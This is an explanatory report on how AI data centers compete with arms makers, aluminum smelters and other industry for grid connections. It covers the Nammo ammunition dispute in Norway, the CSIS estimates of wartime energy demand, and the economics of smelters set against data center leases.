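# When AI Data Centers Compete with Defense and Industry for Grid Power

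## How does a large user get electricity, and what is scarce?

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centers, and the largest new ones draw as much electricity as heavy industrial plants. In many places, developers are requesting grid connections faster than grid companies can build them. In some regions, arms makers, aluminum smelters, steelworks and chip factories are waiting for the same power lines and substations. Grid companies, regulators and governments therefore have to decide whom to connect, when, and on what terms.

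Many of these disputes depend on the difference between power and energy. Power is the rate at which a user draws electricity at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW). Energy is the amount a user consumes over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A factory that constantly draws 100 MW uses 100 MWh in an hour and 876,000 MWh in a year of 8,760 hours. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW), and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). "Capacity" means the highest power that a plant, line or connection can handle.

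### World demand and the size of one user

Data centers used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centers would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, double the current level, as Kitson reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026).

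That projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Evans's *IEA* (2026), an article in the climate publication Carbon Brief, explains that the scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but includes pledges only when firm policy backs them. A change of policy or a fall in AI investment would therefore change the projection.

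Even if data centers double their electricity use, they will remain a small part of world demand. The IEA's earlier estimate for 2030, 950 TWh, was around 3% of the total, and data centers accounted for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in demand up to then. The agency bases its estimate on expected server shipments, and kept it close to the 2025 version despite booming investment because it judged that financial constraints and physical bottlenecks would slow construction. The estimate therefore describes what developers will probably manage to build and power, which may be less than they would build if they could connect to the grid quickly.

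The table compares the electricity use of four single sites, each running at full load all year. Ammunition makers seldom publish how much power their plants use, and chip factories vary widely in their use, so the first two rows use round, assumed figures to show proportions.

| User | Power | Energy in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition plant (assumed) | 10 MW | 87,600 MWh |
| Chip factory (assumed) | 100 MW | 876,000 MWh |
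| Large aluminum smelter | about 480 MW | about 4.2 million MWh |
| Gigawatt AI campus | 1,000 MW | 8.76 million MWh |

About 55 campuses of 1 GW each, running at full load, would use as much electricity as all the world's data centers did in 2025. Campuses of this size are no longer unusual among planned projects. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, roughly Britain's peak demand, according to the IEA's November outlook as Eastmoney reported it in *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). That averages more than 500 MW per project, a little more than the smelter in the table.

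The energy column overstates what a new campus uses in its first years. Operators fill their halls with servers gradually and often ask for a larger connection than they need at the start, but the grid company still has to plan for the megawatts in the contract. A smelter runs close to full load almost all the time.

### What runs short

A country can run short of electricity in several ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

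Energy is short when power plants cannot produce enough over a season or a year. Countries that rely on hydropower face this in dry years, when reservoirs run low. Prices then rise across a whole region.

Generating capacity is short when plants cannot meet demand in the peak hour, even if they produce plenty over the year. Operators have to match supply and demand second by second, and most batteries can fill a gap of only a few hours. A solar surplus in June therefore cannot supply a January evening, when the panels produce nothing. A data center that runs day and night adds nearly its whole load to that evening's peak. PJM, the grid operator for the US mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, guards against shortages with a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in a future year. Customers share the cost.

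Transmission capacity is short when the power plants exist but the high-voltage lines cannot carry their output to the place that needs it. A line heats up and sags as its load rises, which limits how much power it can carry. Operators also keep the load below what the lines could carry together, so that the system keeps working if any one line or transformer suddenly fails. Engineers call this the N-1 rule.

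Finally, the user needs connection equipment: a substation with switchgear and transformers that lower the voltage, and a line to the site. A shortage here may affect a single town.

A made-up substation shows how that happens in a country with energy to spare. It has two transformers of 100 MW each. Under N-1 the grid company can promise only 100 MW, since one transformer may have to carry everything. Existing customers draw 50 MW on average and 90 MW on the coldest evening. Over the year they take 438,000 MWh, half of what a single transformer could deliver. Yet a factory that asks for 40 MW day and night cannot have it, because only 10 MW is left on the coldest evening. A third transformer would make room for the factory if the lines that feed the substation could carry the extra load, but a new nuclear plant elsewhere in the country would not.

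This is easy to miss in regional statistics. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, compared data centers' projected electricity demand in 2030 with each region's generating capacity. The ratio was near 0.5 in Ireland and above 0.25 in Oregon, a level at which they think a region may need dedicated new transmission or extra support at peak hours. It was below 0.10 in Texas and Japan.

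The contrast between regions is plausible because data centers cluster, but the inputs are uncertain. The researchers used language models to infer where six large firms will build from company reports, policy documents and news. Their index counts power plants but not power lines, so Texas could score low even if a substation outside Dallas were full.

### From request to power

Suppose a developer wants 300 MW for a new data center. A smelter or a steelworks would go through much the same steps.

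A large user usually applies to the company that owns the local grid, stating the site, the number of megawatts, the date it wants power and how fast its load will grow. In the United States such a customer is called a "large load", though the threshold is unsettled. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, proposed in June 2026 to set it at 50 MW for a single site, according to the law firm Orrick in *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). The energy secretary's October 2025 proposal, which started the process, had used 20 MW. In Norway grid companies have a statutory duty to connect customers and must process requests without undue delay, according to the law firm Sands in *Prioritisation of Grid Connections in Light of National Security Considerations*.

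The next step is the grid study. Engineers add the 300 MW to a computer model of the grid at its busiest hour, then remove one line or transformer at a time and look for overloads elsewhere. They also check whether the voltage stays stable when the load changes suddenly. This check is more important for AI data centers because their servers' load can repeatedly swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Studies can take a long time, so some operators have tried to shorten them. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, has adopted a process for very large loads that should allow decisions within 90 days.

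If the model shows overloads, the study lists the upgrades needed, with costs and dates. These may include a new transformer, a stronger section of line or a whole substation. Customers normally pay for equipment that serves only them. Paying for reinforcement deeper in the grid is more disputed, because other customers' bills cover whatever the new customer does not pay. In its June 2026 orders, FERC told the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to address this issue, among others, and to make upgrade costs more transparent.

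When the developer accepts the terms, the grid company reserves the capacity. Every later study treats the 300 MW as taken, even if nothing has been built on the site. A reservation can therefore block another user for years before anyone draws power under it.

Utilities in the United States increasingly sign transmission security agreements, in which large customers back their plans with money. In November 2025 FERC approved one between PECO, the utility that serves Philadelphia, and Amazon Data Services for a planned data center in Pennsylvania. According to Orrick, these agreements usually require the customer to show that it is ready to proceed, post financial security, commit to a minimum contribution to the utility's revenue, make up any shortfall, and pay a fee if it leaves. The security has matched the site's expected energy cost over a first term that often lasts ten years. A developer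 with a weak project will hesitate to accept these terms, though it may cost little to hold a place in the queue without them.

Energization is the last step. Crews build and test the upgrades, the utility switches the site on, and the load increases in agreed stages. The connection gives the customer only the right to draw power. The customer buys the energy under a separate arrangement, from the utility or, where the market is open, from another supplier.

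### Firm and flexible connections

The made-up substation had no room for the factory because the grid company had to plan for a transformer failure on the coldest evening. On an ordinary day, both transformers work and could easily carry the existing 90 MW plus the new 40 MW. The company could therefore offer the factory a firm connection for 10 MW, which is always available, and a flexible connection (called "non-firm" in American rules) for 30 MW, which it may cut if a transformer fails. Such a cut is called curtailment.

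Some grid companies can already connect large users on the condition that their power may be cut or limited. In June 2026 FERC approved a service at the Southwest Power Pool that lets large loads take non-firm power for up to seven years while the grid company builds the upgrades for firm service. Norwegian grid companies and their customers can agree on conditions such as disconnection or a cap on consumption. The IEA recommends offering data centers faster connection in return for flexibility.

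The value of a flexible connection depends on what the user does with the power. A data center can postpone some of its computing, or switch to batteries and generators. A smelter can reduce its load for a short time, but after several hours without power the metal in its cells begins to freeze. A cheap and early flexible connection may be useless to such a user unless the contract limits how long a cut can last.

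### The other permits

A site also needs permission from bodies that have no part in the grid study. The table shows the usual arrangement in the United States and, for comparison, England.

| Permit | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Land use and building | City or county | Local council, in most cases |
| Air emissions, chiefly from on-site generators | State or local air agency, under the federal Clean Air Act | Environment Agency |
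| Taking water from rivers or wells | State agency, with rules that vary widely | Environment Agency |
| Major new power lines | State utility commission in most states, plus federal agencies on federal land | Energy secretary, for large overhead lines |

Each application has its own timetable, and a project can hold a grid reservation and still fail to win county board approval. Opposition and local concerns blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by the IEA. By September 2026, local opposition and shortages of skilled labor and equipment were threatening even prominent projects backed by big technology companies, as Martucci reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026).

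### First come, first served

The interconnection queue is the list of projects waiting for a grid operator to study and approve them. Traditionally, capacity goes to whoever applied first, whatever the use. In Norway, for example, the law as it stood in March 2026, when the government proposed to change it, required grid companies to allocate capacity by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. They could treat customers differently only for grid-related reasons. Sands notes that the authorities had no legal basis for ranking users on security grounds.

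Under such a rule, an ammunition plant that applies a day after a data center stands behind it in the queue. There are good reasons for this. A grid company is a monopoly, and if it could pick customers by merit, it could also favor its own affiliates or applicants with political connections. Anyone can check the date on an application, but merit is much harder to judge, and the engineers who run the study have neither the mandate nor the knowledge to decide whether artillery shells matter more than computing.

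A company also cannot pay for an earlier place in the queue, although it may be able to buy a site that already has a connection.

Now that connection queues are long, a project's place in line can decide whether a factory opens this decade. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects are stalled in queues worldwide. That total includes wind farms, solar parks and batteries as well as large loads, so it does not measure unmet demand. The projects also vary widely in quality, because a rule that rewards early filing encourages speculative applications that may never lead to a real facility. Some operators and governments have started to change the rule, for instance by adding maturity criteria, which test readiness through factors such as land and planning consent.

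### Why the grid takes longer than the data center

A developer can build a data center in a year or two because one owner is building on one plot, often from a standard design with partly assembled parts. A power line may cross the land of hundreds of owners and the territory of several authorities, any of whom can object. Large transformers and the large turbines in gas-fired power plants are each made to order by a small group of manufacturers.

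The IEA reports these waiting times:

- two to three years on average for a transformer;
- around five years for a gas turbine, after orders jumped by 70% in 2025;
- as long as five to ten years for a grid connection in many jurisdictions.

These periods can overlap, so the connection date depends on the slowest item. A developer who orders a transformer today may receive it years before the line meant to feed it is finished.

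Waiting is especially expensive for AI companies. A cutting-edge AI data center, including its computers, can cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant. At that rate, a gigawatt campus costs $40 billion to $50 billion. Companies don't want to tie up that much money in a building without power, and a rival that gets electricity two years earlier can sell computing in the meantime. Some developers have turned to on-site power plants that serve the data center directly, but these need turbines too.

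Other industries can also finish a facility before its grid connection is ready. A new chip factory, for example, takes about two years to bring into operation. AI developers differ mainly in how much power they request and how much they can spend to shorten the wait.

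## Has defense production lost power to data centers, and could it in a war?

Arms makers and AI developers apply to the same grid companies for power, though arms makers usually request far less. In March 2023 the head of a Norwegian ammunition company publicly complained that a data center had blocked the company's growth. Norway's parliament was still dealing with the consequences three years later.

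Nammo, owned jointly by the Norwegian state and a Finnish state-controlled defense company, makes artillery shells and rocket motors at Raufoss, north of Oslo. Its chief executive, Morten Brandtzæg, told the Financial Times that Nammo could not expand its largest factory because a new data center, built mainly for the video app TikTok, was using up the region's spare electricity. He said Nammo's growth was "challenged by the storage of cat videos", according to Silicon UK's *TikTok Data Centre Blamed For Hampering Ukraine Ammo Production*.

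### The complaint of 2023

Russia had invaded Ukraine a year earlier, and Brandtzæg said demand for artillery rounds was more than 15 times normal. Ukraine was firing about 6,000 rounds a day, roughly what a small European country orders in a year.

Elvia, the local grid company, confirmed that it had promised its spare capacity to the data center and had none left. DefenseMirror reported that Elvia's communications manager, Morten Schau, called the grid "more or less full" and said the company could not choose between customers. Capacity went to the first applicant with a mature project.

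Elvia's reply to the Financial Times weakens Nammo's complaint. Elvia said that "if Nammo orders capacity," it would take time to provide because the transmission network needed strengthening. The wording suggests that Nammo had not yet formally asked for the power. If so, the data center had reached a nearly full grid first rather than overtaking a waiting arms plant, and Nammo was worried about factories it might want later.

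The two users differ greatly in size. The Norwegian developer Green Mountain (2023) planned five buildings of 30 MW each near Hamar, about 25 km east of Raufoss across Lake Mjøsa. TikTok signed for three of them, with an option on the other two by 2025. Green Mountain's chief executive said the company chose the region partly because it had enough power. The table compares these loads with the needs that Norway's energy minister, Terje Aasland, listed for Nammo in a letter to a parliamentary committee, Energidepartementet's *Svar på spørsmål 1-5 i henvendelse vedr. strømforsyning til industribedriften Nammo* (2025).

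| Load | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data center, first TikTok contract | 90 MW | Signed by March 2023 |
| Data center, full site | 150 MW | Option up to 2025 |
| Nammo, first allotment | 7 MW | Autumn 2023 |
| Nammo, addition | about 4 MW | Autumn 2024 |
| Nammo, expected request | about 3 MW | For 2026 |
| Nammo, possible further need | 10 to 15 MW | For 2028 to 2030 |

All of Nammo's entries together come to between 24 and 29 MW, less than one of the five data center buildings.

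The Hamar site was meant to keep TikTok's European users' data in Europe, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, so it was not an AI project in the narrow sense. This makes little difference to the grid, since 90 MW of video storage uses as much transformer capacity as 90 MW of AI computing. But the case is evidence about large data centers in general, and it predates most of the AI building boom.

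### How the expansion got its power

Nammo did expand. In July 2024, the Norwegian state agreed to pay more than NOK 1 billion toward a new production line that can raise output of the most modern shells tenfold, according to the government's *Agreement will significantly expand production of Norwegian artillery ammunition* (2024). Nammo promised to have the line running by the end of 2026 and to maintain the capacity for at least 15 years. Construction had begun by December 2024, according to Forecast International's *Nammo Begins Construction of New Ammunition Plant in Norway* (2024). In 2026, Nammo expected its new press and machining factory to start making shells later that year, according to the company's *Building Industrial Capacity for the Future*.

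Nammo got the power through the ordinary queue. Elvia allotted 7 MW in the autumn of 2023, about half a year after the complaint and well before the state signed its agreement. The existing grid supplied 5 MW, and the other 2 MW depended on equipment due in 2026. A year later Elvia connected about 4 MW more as "ordinary consumption". Norway uses this category for households, smaller businesses and essential services such as water and health care, and government policy is that they should get a connection even when the higher levels of the grid are full. Nammo says it asked for about 10 MW and received it. The power covered the press and machining factory, a third rocket-motor line, a factory for the combustible cases of 155 mm rounds, and extensions to two other buildings.

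Aasland did not explain how Elvia found 5 MW in a grid that it had called more or less full in March 2023. The small size of the load probably helped, since a substation with no room for another data center may well have room for a few megawatts.

There was also a shortage inside the industrial park at Raufoss. In February 2025 Elvia asked the Norwegian energy regulator, NVE, for permission to install a transformer it had in storage and build a small switching station. It also wanted to let the 66-kilovolt line from the town of Gjøvik run hotter, which raises its limit without new wires or pylons. NVE (2025) approved the plan about six weeks later, saying that relatively small investments would quickly add capacity. Without the work, Elvia expected its halt on new connections to continue, in breach of its duty to connect customers.

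This equipment serves Raufoss, and the data center across the lake does not depend on it, so part of the shortage would probably have arisen without TikTok. The data center may still have taken up capacity on upstream lines that both places share, which would fit Elvia's remark about the transmission network. Stortinget's *Innst. 493 S* also lists the long time it takes to plan and license grid projects among the main reasons capacity is hard to get in Norway.

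The data center itself had to wait for the substation and other installations that would connect it, which NVE did not license until February 2024 (NVE, 2024). In a separate decision, NVE also fined Green Mountain's local subsidiary NOK 2 million for putting up pylon frames, transformer foundations and a control building without a license. So in March 2023 the data center held only a reservation.

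### What Nammo still lacked

The later needs in the table were less certain. By March 2025 Nammo had not sent the grid company, Elvia, the documents that show a project is mature, so Elvia could not reserve capacity for them. Aasland promised that if the normal process failed and Nammo had tried everything else, the government would ensure it got the capacity in time, although the law still did not allow priority on security grounds.

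Officials were slow to fill the gap. While drafting new maturity rules, they had seen that security might need priority, and they announced a working group in May 2024. It first met that August and had until April 2025 to report, according to the minister's second letter, Energidepartementet's *Svar på oppfølgingsspørsmål vedr. strømforsyning til forsvarsindustribedriften Nammo* (2025). Meanwhile, members of Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, proposed that the government ask companies with large reservations near planned defense plants whether they needed all of that capacity at once.

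In June 2026 Norway's parliament unanimously changed the energy act to let the government give priority for grid power on national security grounds. Nammo's information director, Thorstein Korsvold, then called power for the company's new factories "absolutely decisive", and the change could create 700 jobs at Raufoss, according to ABC Nyheter's *Nammo kan få strøm til nye fabrikker etter lovendring* (2026).

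The dispute seems to have affected Nammo's certainty about future factories more than Ukraine's supply of shells. There is no sign that a running line at Raufoss stopped for lack of power, and the group's revenue rose by 32.5% in 2025, according to Nammo (2026). In 2023 Brandtzæg warned that Nammo might have to put a factory elsewhere in Norway or abroad. Nammo has since begun one in Denmark, though it has not blamed the Norwegian grid for that choice.

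Other obstacles have slowed Norwegian ammunition projects. In November 2026 the defense ministry ended a NOK 160 million grant to Nammo after the company left a European project to make propellant charges, which drive shells out of a gun. The ministry did not say why Nammo had left. Teige (2026) reported in *Nammo trekker seg fra ammunisjonsprosjekt* that two explosives projects at another manufacturer, Chemring Nobel, are running late, partly because of ground conditions at the site.

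### The suggestion of Chinese intent

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. Asked whether it was a coincidence that a Chinese company stood in the way of a defense plant, Brandtzæg answered, "I will not rule out that it's not by pure coincidence." Three years later, Kayser-Bril noted in *Despite plenty of renewable energy, data centers split Norwegian society* that Brandtzæg had offered no evidence.

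There are good reasons to doubt the suggestion. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that such projects take a long time to prepare and that Green Mountain would have led the search for a site. The developer had ordinary commercial reasons to build there, including land already zoned for the purpose and skilled workers nearby. Anyone trying to deprive Nammo of power would also have needed to know how full the local grid was and how much power Nammo would later want, which Nammo itself had not settled two years after the complaint.

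Theo Bertram, then TikTok's head of European government relations, replied that international investors owned most of the company, but that does not settle who controls it. The manager of the industrial park at Raufoss worried instead that the data center might be used for espionage. A government could take that risk seriously even if the site was chosen for innocent reasons, but the risk has little to do with electricity.

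### How common is the problem?

Nammo's case alone cannot show how often arms plants, shipyards or military bases lose out to data centers for power. Some companies may prefer not to disclose a shortage, because an adversary can infer something about a plant's output from its power use, and customers may worry if a supplier admits it lacks electricity.

American evidence is mainly about what could happen. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, looked for places where energy could limit American arms production. Its March 2026 paper, *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base*, includes no example of a defense supplier that lost a grid connection to a data center. The cases of lost output it describes resulted from a winter storm and high electricity prices.

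### Armed forces as landlords and customers

Armed forces also help data centers get built. A July 2025 executive order required the US defense secretary to identify suitable sites on military installations and lease them competitively for data centers and related infrastructure. That October, the US Air Force invited proposals for AI data centers on unused land at five of its bases. In Norway, one of Green Mountain's older data centers, near Stavanger, occupies a former high-security NATO site inside a mountain.

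Leasing land on a military base saves a developer from finding a site elsewhere and perhaps from some local opposition, but the data center still needs electricity. It will compete with the base for power if both draw on the same substation, but the base may gain a backup if the data center brings its own power plant. American law lets the military accept rent in kind, including utility services, so a commander can bargain for backup power as part of the lease.

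The US Defense Department also buys AI. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A rule that puts defense ahead of data centers is therefore harder to apply than it may seem. Some of the computing in a commercial data center may serve the military, and a grid engineer cannot tell which part.

### Power shortages in the two world wars

During the First World War, power shortages kept chemical, steel and metal plants across the American Northeast below capacity, according to CSIS researchers. Before the Second World War, the government surveyed the country's power supply and steered new power plants to where war industries would need them. It also ordered utilities to link their systems in "power pools" so that regions with spare power could supply those that were short. Electricity demand rose by 68% between 1939 and 1945, about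 9% a year, but no shortage stalled war production.

The comparison with today is imperfect because war industry drove much of the growth in demand in the 1940s, and the government planned for it. If a war began in the late 2020s, commercial users would already have taken up the grid's capacity. CSIS set out to estimate how much energy demand war production would add.

### Three levels of mobilization

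The researchers, Joseph Majkut, Alexander Palmer and Raj Sawhney, wrote three scenarios for American arms production:

- The baseline assumes small increases over current output.
- The buildup assumes enough output for the armed services to reach their stated size, or an ambitious but achievable size where they have stated none.
- The war rate assumes that the whole of society mobilizes for a war of about five years in the Indo-Pacific.

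The researchers based the war rate on published estimates of losses in wargames and the record of American mobilization in the Second World War. Several experts told them that budgets would limit production well before energy did, and some analysts doubt that the country would ever mobilize on that scale again. The researchers still assumed it would because that puts the greatest demand on the energy system, so the war rate is a deliberately extreme case rather than a forecast.

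They then estimated the energy embodied in each weapon's materials. The embodied energy of a material is all the energy used to produce it, from mining to the finished metal or part, whether from electricity, gas or coal. CSIS used 25.3 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram for steel, 155 for aluminum, 361 for titanium and 748.8 for parts rich in circuit boards. For each weapon, the researchers multiplied the weight of each material or part by its energy figure, added up the results, and multiplied the total by the number of weapons a year.

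A hypothetical missile with 300 kg of aluminum, 100 kg of steel and 20 kg of electronics would have an embodied energy of about 64,000 MJ, with 46,500 MJ from the aluminum, 2,530 MJ from the steel and 14,976 MJ from the electronics. The electronics would make up 5% of the weight but 23% of the energy. Making 10,000 of these missiles a year would take 0.64 petajoules (PJ), where one petajoule is a billion megajoules.

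CSIS estimated 17.4 PJ a year for the war rate. Munitions and unmanned systems account for about 60% of it, naval vessels for 24% and combat aircraft for 15%.

### From petajoules to gigawatts

One megawatt-hour is 3,600 MJ, so 17.4 PJ equals about 4.8 million MWh, or an average of 0.55 GW over the 8,760 hours of a year. CSIS states that the buildup needs 1.8 times the baseline energy and the war rate needs 5 times, which gives the other two rows in the table.

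| Scenario | Energy in a year | Steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | about 3.5 PJ | 0.11 GW |
| Buildup | about 6.3 PJ | 0.20 GW |
| War rate | 17.4 PJ | 0.55 GW |

On this estimate, producing all the materials for an all-out war effort would take a little over half the power of a one-gigawatt AI campus. Total American energy use is nearly 5,700 times what those materials would need. CSIS accepts that the national supply would be sufficient, but sees the danger in particular regions.

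The need for electricity is smaller still, because embodied energy includes fuels as well as electricity. A tonne of aluminum embodies about 43 MWh (155 MJ per kilogram), but smelting it takes only about 14 MWh of electricity. CSIS's war rate includes 7,068 terajoules (TJ, a thousandth of a petajoule) for aluminum, or about 45,600 tonnes. Smelting that much would take about 73 MW around the clock, roughly 15% of the draw of one large 480 MW smelter.

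By the same division, the war rate's 3,428 TJ corresponds to about 135,000 tonnes of steel. The weapons in the scenario would use just over 0.1 percent of American steel capacity, which CSIS puts at about 110 million tons a year.

This matters for a central step in CSIS's argument, that plants would have to run harder and draw more power in a mobilization. For steel, the government could instead shift a small share of output from cars and buildings to ships, which would hardly change the mills' power use. The argument is stronger for titanium and specialized electronics, because few plants can do that work and some might have to expand.

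### How far to trust the estimate

The researchers expect their total to be too low. They counted only some of the weapons that a mobilization would require, used energy figures for civilian-grade materials, and left out the energy used to produce and assemble the weapons. The last omission matters because Nammo needed power for presses, machining halls and a rocket-motor line. Machining also turns much of the metal bought for an aircraft part into scrap. The true figure could be several times higher. At ten times the estimate, steel would still take only about 1% of capacity, but aluminum would need more than one large smelter.

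The total would also fall a good deal if the navy bought far fewer unmanned surface vessels, which account for nearly half of the combined increase in aluminum and electronics between the buildup and the war rate.

CSIS gives inconsistent figures for growth in demand. One passage gives a fivefold rise from baseline to war rate, another gives a range of 3 to 14 times across the steel, titanium, electronics and aluminum industries, and the conclusion gives two to six times. The fivefold figure fits the rest of the data best. CSIS reports that demand rises about tenfold for aluminum, fourfold for electronics and titanium, and threefold for steel. Weighted by each material's energy, these average almost exactly five, and none reaches 14.

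The researchers identified weak regions using the Power System Vulnerability Index, which scores each county by how often, how long and how severely its power has failed. Counties with scores above 75 hold 73% of American titanium capacity. An outage index is a reasonable guide to whether a furnace will lose power in a storm, but a poor guide to whether a data center will take the capacity a new furnace needs, because a full substation can run for years without an outage while the grid company turns applicants away.

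Their second measure is the volatility of winter gas prices between 2019 and 2024, which they treat as a sign that pipelines cannot deliver enough gas. Texas and Oklahoma score especially high, but the storm of February 2021 probably accounts for much of that.

The American Gas Foundation, a gas-industry body, supported the project, as CSIS discloses. The funding does not affect the arithmetic, but it is a reason to read the paper's recommendations on gas with care. The paper calls for faster permits for pipelines as well as power lines, and for ensuring that limits on fossil fuels in federal buildings do not delay energy projects at military factories.

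### Where the plants and the data centers meet

CSIS's strongest argument is geographic. PJM's region holds 55% of American titanium capacity, 50% of aluminum, 31% of steel and 12% of chipmaking. Developers plan 48.5 GW of data centers there, about 30% of the region's peak demand of 161 GW in the summer of 2025. The war-rate load for the whole country is 0.55 GW, about 1% of those planned data centers. Sofi (2026) concludes from these figures, in the commentary *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*, that the risk is to the region's ability to raise production quickly.

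Planned capacity can mislead, however. The same CSIS data show 163 GW of data centers in development in the area served by ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas. That is more than PJM's peak demand, and developers will not build all of it.

The regional shares also don't show which plants would be affected. PJM covers all or part of 13 states. A titanium plant in Ohio and a cluster of data centers in Virginia rely on some of the same power plants when supply is tight, but they may not share a substation or local line. The figures are therefore evidence of a possible shortage of generating capacity across the region. Showing that a data center could keep a particular arms supplier from connecting would require examining the grid around the supplier's plant, as NVE and Elvia did at Raufoss.

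CSIS researchers give two accounts of whether data centers and arms suppliers compete for power. In one passage they describe data centers as "competing for the same transmission capacities", power plants and gas that arms suppliers may need. A few paragraphs later they write that the challenge is not competition between the two loads, and that "grid infrastructure must accommodate both". Both descriptions can be right at different times, because a region can build enough for everyone over ten years but mostly has to divide what exists in the next two or three.

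### How a war plant could go short

A data center cannot take over the grid connection of a steelworks that is already running. New and expanded plants are more exposed, because they need capacity that someone else may have reserved. Nammo was in this position, and an American supplier would be too if it had to add furnaces or a second production line in a war.

Operating factories can still lose power when the whole region is short. During the Texas winter storm of February 13 to 17, 2021, gas wells and pipelines could not deliver enough fuel to power plants while demand for heating soared. The authorities asked Samsung, NXP and Infineon to shut their chip factories to preserve power for homes, and the companies lost weeks of production and scrapped silicon wafers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The shortage, which data centers did not cause, shows that a strategically important factory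 can have lower priority than households when power runs out. Each new data center that keeps drawing on the grid during such a shortage makes it worse.

CSIS treats data centers and factories as about equally unable to cut their use, which seems too pessimistic about data centers with backup generators.

Time is the harder constraint in a war. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, already rates PJM at elevated risk of a capacity shortfall and expects the risk to be high by 2029. PJM's interim chief executive said in early 2026 that meaningful new generating capacity was unlikely before 2032. Companies with signed agreements for 46 GW of projects have been unable to start building. The wait to connect new projects, mainly power plants, has grown from two years to eight.

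The war in CSIS's extreme scenario lasts about five years, and a power plant whose owner applied for a grid connection on the first day could still be waiting for it when the war ended. CSIS therefore wants the Defense Department to identify in peacetime its critical suppliers and the power lines and pipelines that serve them, and to open a faster route for permits and financing. In April 2026, President Trump formally found that the constrained grid was a growing threat to national defense, which allows federal money to be spent on grid equipment. But CSIS points out that the department often does not know who supplies its suppliers, so it may not know which substations defense production depends on.

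## Why do smelters and factories lose power to data centers?

The outcome of Nammo's dispute in Norway depended on who had applied first, but in the American aluminum industry the competition is mostly about price. A data center developer can offer more than a smelter for a long-term power contract, or for an old factory site that already has a grid connection. Data centers can also raise the power bill of a factory hundreds of miles away, because grid operators buy generating capacity for the data centers they expect and spread the cost over all customers.

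### What a ten-dollar rise does to a smelter

A smelter makes aluminum by passing a strong current through alumina, an oxide of aluminum, dissolved in molten salt. The current separates the metal from the oxygen. Each tonne of metal takes about 14 to 15 MWh of electricity, and better equipment can reduce that only slightly.

A smelter that draws 480 MW all year uses about 4.2 million MWh. If the price of power rises by $10 per MWh, the owner pays $42 million more a year, or $140 to $150 more per tonne of aluminum. In February 2026 a tonne sold for about $3,010 on the London Metal Exchange, based on prices in Andy Home's Reuters column *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminum smelter shuts* (2026). The increase takes about 5% of that, and the owner still has to buy alumina, replace the carbon electrodes and pay the staff.

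Aluminum companies therefore want low electricity prices fixed far in advance. Alcoa's chief financial officer, Molly Beerman, told a conference in December 2025 that the company looks for $30 to $40 per MWh and that data centers were paying more than $100 (S&P Global, 2026). The center for industrial materials at SAFE, an American energy-policy group, estimates that a new American smelter needs about $40 per MWh for decades to compete worldwide, while a data center still operates normally at about $115, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026).

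Wholesale prices in PJM's region are well above what a smelter can pay. The wholesale price, including transmission and capacity, rose from $55.52 per MWh in 2024 to $82.67 in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The table shows what three price levels mean for a smelter that uses 14.5 MWh per tonne.

| Power price per MWh | Power cost per tonne | Share of a $3,010 metal price |
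|---|---|---|
| $40 (a new smelter's target) | $580 | 19% |
| $83 (PJM wholesale average, 2025) | about $1,200 | 40% |
| $115 (tolerable for a data center) | about $1,670 | 55% |

American smelters get more than the London price. The United States has charged a 50% import tariff on most foreign aluminum since June 2025, and in February 2026 Midwest buyers paid a premium of $2,290 per tonne over London. Spread over the 14.5 MWh needed to smelt a tonne, the premium is about $158 per MWh, more than enough on paper to cover the gap between $40 and $115. Home thought it telling that even this had not saved the smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky.

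The most likely explanation is that a president can lower a tariff in a day, while Century Aluminum, which owned Hawesville, plans new smelters over 30 to 50 years. A bank that lends billions for such a plant has to consider whether the plant would survive at the London price.

### What a data center can pay

Hawesville also shows how much rent a data center can bring in on the same grid connection. In July 2026 TeraWulf, the developer that had bought the site, leased it to the AI company Anthropic for 20 years for about $19 billion (Skibell, 2026, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*). The campus will have up to 401 MW for the servers themselves (ServerNews, 2026, *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data*). The rent averages $950 million a year, which is about $270 for each MWh the servers would use at full load, or about $226 per MWh if the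 site's whole 480 MW connection were used continuously.

A smelter selling at the London price takes in about $208 per MWh, close to the data center landlord's $226, but it has to pay for raw materials and electricity out of that money. The landlord is paid for a building and a grid connection, and tenants in such leases usually pay for power separately and bring their own computers.

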